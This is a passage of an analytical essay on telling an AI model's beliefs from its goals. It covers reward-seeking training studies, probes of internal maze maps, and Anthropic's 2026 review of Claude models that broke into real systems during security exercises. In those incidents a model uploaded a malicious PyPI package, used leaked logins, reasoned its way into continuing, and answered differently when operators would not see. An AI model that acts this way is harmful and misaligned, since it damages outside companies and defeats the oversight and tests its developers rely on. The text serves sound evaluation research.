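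A known training history is only partly reliable for checking claims about a model's goals, because it records what the makers tried to produce, and training can produce something else. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, it was worse at exploiting the omitted biases than when they trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. Someone who knew only that the makers had trained both versions to exploit reward models would have attributed the same goal to both. A model's behaviour on the omitted biases is better evidence that it has the general objective, so the standard for checking these claims also depends on a test of present behaviour.

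Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked their method. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They blame the training rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the new training had moved it towards users. This is plausible, but if researchers blame the training whenever the method's result doesn't match the goal they trained for, the check can't show that the method is wrong.

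### Inferring beliefs and goals together

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two help to predict the third. A person who takes an umbrella, for example, probably believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, but she might instead expect no rain and want to return the umbrella to a friend. With animals, observers can usually assume a desire for food, safety or a mate and work out the beliefs from the actions. With language models, observers are often unsure of both beliefs and desires, so many combinations fit the same behaviour.

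An invented example shows how serious this can be. An AI agent in a security exercise is deciding whether to break into a computer that may belong to a real company. Let p be the probability it gives to the computer's being real, and c the importance it gives to harming a real company, on a scale where progress in the exercise is worth 1. The agent breaks in if

p × c < 1

A cautious agent with c = 10 breaks in if it thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the computer is real, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A callous agent with c = 0.5 breaks in even if it is 90 per cent sure that the computer is real, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The break-in alone therefore can't show whether an agent is cautious or callous. If the observer can convince both agents that the computer is very probably real, the cautious one stops, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the callous one continues.

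Smith and colleagues give reasons why it is hard to change a language model's beliefs in this controlled way. A model may respond to a description of a situation by role-playing, so its behaviour may reveal little about what it believes. In a conversation, it can also do little except produce more text. A person who says the safe is empty and then goes to open it has shown what he believes, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to trust.

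Training on invented documents offers a partial answer, since it is meant to fix the model's belief and leave only its desire unknown. Smith and colleagues had already warned that such training sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Researchers therefore still have to check whether the model holds the belief, which was the original problem. Højmark and colleagues reply, in effect, that two copies trained to hold opposite beliefs behaved very differently, which would be hard to explain if neither had absorbed anything. This is good evidence that the documents changed something relevant, but not that they changed only beliefs about the grader.

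Another reply is to study agents that act as well as talk. An agent that writes files, spends money or attacks a computer reveals more about what it expects to happen. Smith and colleagues recommend such studies but warn that complicated tasks also allow more explanations of an agent's behavior.

Some uncertainty about a model's goal may be harmless, because two descriptions of the goal may predict the same behaviour in every situation that matters. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who says he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes he left it "in the bedroom" or "on a flat surface", and both beliefs would usually lead him to look in the same places. But the difference between the rival explanations of reward-seeking matters, because a model that seeks reward only to avoid retraining could become dangerous once it no longer expected to be retrained.

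### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Researchers can also look for an agent's beliefs in its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B mazes drawn in text and told it to reach a certain square. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes with more walls. The researchers then trained a probe to predict each square's contents from the model's activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

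This gave the researchers a rough map of the maze as the model represented it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. Someone who watched only the moves might have counted all of these as failures to pursue the goal, when the model may have been pursuing it with a faulty map. However, two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

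It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map. The model's moves did not change when the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the points where the probe had read it. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

The researchers stated the goal in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model pursued a known goal rather than whether a probe could discover an unknown one. But the model also seemed to have a preference that nobody had asked for. One kind of maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

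Other researchers have looked inside models for a signal of how well the model is doing. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, a 2026 paper, describes models trained with rewards and punishments in a maze whose contents had no pleasant or unpleasant associations. The researchers extracted one pattern of activity for rewarded paths and another for punished paths, and the two were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks made the models more uncertain and more likely to refuse or to go back over their work excessively. The patterns had similar effects in models that had never seen the maze. The researchers therefore conclude that training used an existing representation of success and failure, but they do not claim that the models feel anything.

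In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found that a related pattern in the model Qwen3-8B distinguished correct code from corrupted code. Strengthening this pattern made the model correct itself less.

These findings don't by themselves reveal a model's goal, because they identify a representation of success but don't show what the model counts as success. To test this, researchers could give a coding model a high score for a broken program and a low score for a working one, and see which event activates the pattern for things going well. If the high score activates it, that would be evidence of reward-seeking. But the model might also respond to the high score because it took the score as a sign that the program worked, so the researchers would have to make the fault obvious.

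The findings also complicate claims about selected functions. If a representation of success formed in pre-training, reinforcement learning can't explain its origin. But reinforcement learning might still give it a new function by preserving it for a new effect, much as insect wings may have first kept insects warm and were later selected for flight.

### Why Claude models entered outside systems

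A real case shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, for someone in the exercise to install. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

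In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to a mistaken belief, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, in which they pursued the task even when this could do harm. In the example of the two agents, biased reasoning keeps p too low, and recklessness is a low value of c.

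To study the model's beliefs, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1 per cent. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but apparently did not do so during the task. Its answers also depended on who might read them. When Anthropic stopped the task at various points and asked about real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 per cent when the question came as a note that the operators would not see.

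To test whether different beliefs would have led to different actions, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the exercise and changed the evidence it saw. At the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real system made it more likely to say that the target might be real, with the share of runs rising from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, whatever the evidence. This counts against the idea that the model was a cautious agent with a mistaken belief.

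A message stating outright that the target was on the public internet had a much larger effect. After seeing it, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. These results would fit an agent with c = 1.05, which would carry on at p = 0.9 and stop at p = 0.99. Such an agent would care only slightly more about avoiding harm to a real company than about making progress in the exercise. But a model can mention a possibility without giving it a probability of 0.9, so the weaker evidence may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed.

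The model's own recent actions may also have made it more likely to continue. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, the model stopped in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three steps after the reminder. Neither p nor c explains this unless one of them changes as the model works.

In another incident, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Its belief about authorisation therefore affected what it did, although it was reckless not to check that belief.

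Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had a goal beyond solving the exercise. It also examined the training history and could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. This reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the training did not directly encourage it. However, training can maintain a trait without making it more common, as natural selection often does. Adding more training tasks meant to improve alignment reduced the biased reasoning, but this does not show where the trait came from.

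### Whether the tests would reveal a greater risk

In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Training may have made the newer models more careful, or they may have become better at recognising a test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

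The same question arose over a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 acted outside the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

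Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training that the models actually received, and tests of the finished models. Using the models' own training as evidence means inferring their goals from their history, so the tests have to rule out goals that the training leaves open. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

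METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Reviewers can judge whether a report's reasoning is sound by reading it, but they can't tell from that whether a dangerous model would have passed the tests it describes.

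A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a safe model has a 95 per cent chance of passing all the tests and a dangerously misaligned one has an 80 per cent chance, because it often recognises a test. A pass then favours safety by a ratio of only

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

Someone who was 90 per cent confident before the tests should be about 91 per cent confident afterwards. If a dangerous model had only a 10 per cent chance of passing, the ratio would be 9.5 and their confidence should rise to about 99 per cent.

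Nobody knows the real probabilities, but Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including an exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits. These may catch the same fault in a later model, but they are weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic also argues in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. That argument doesn't depend on knowing the models' goals, but it may weaken as models become more capable.
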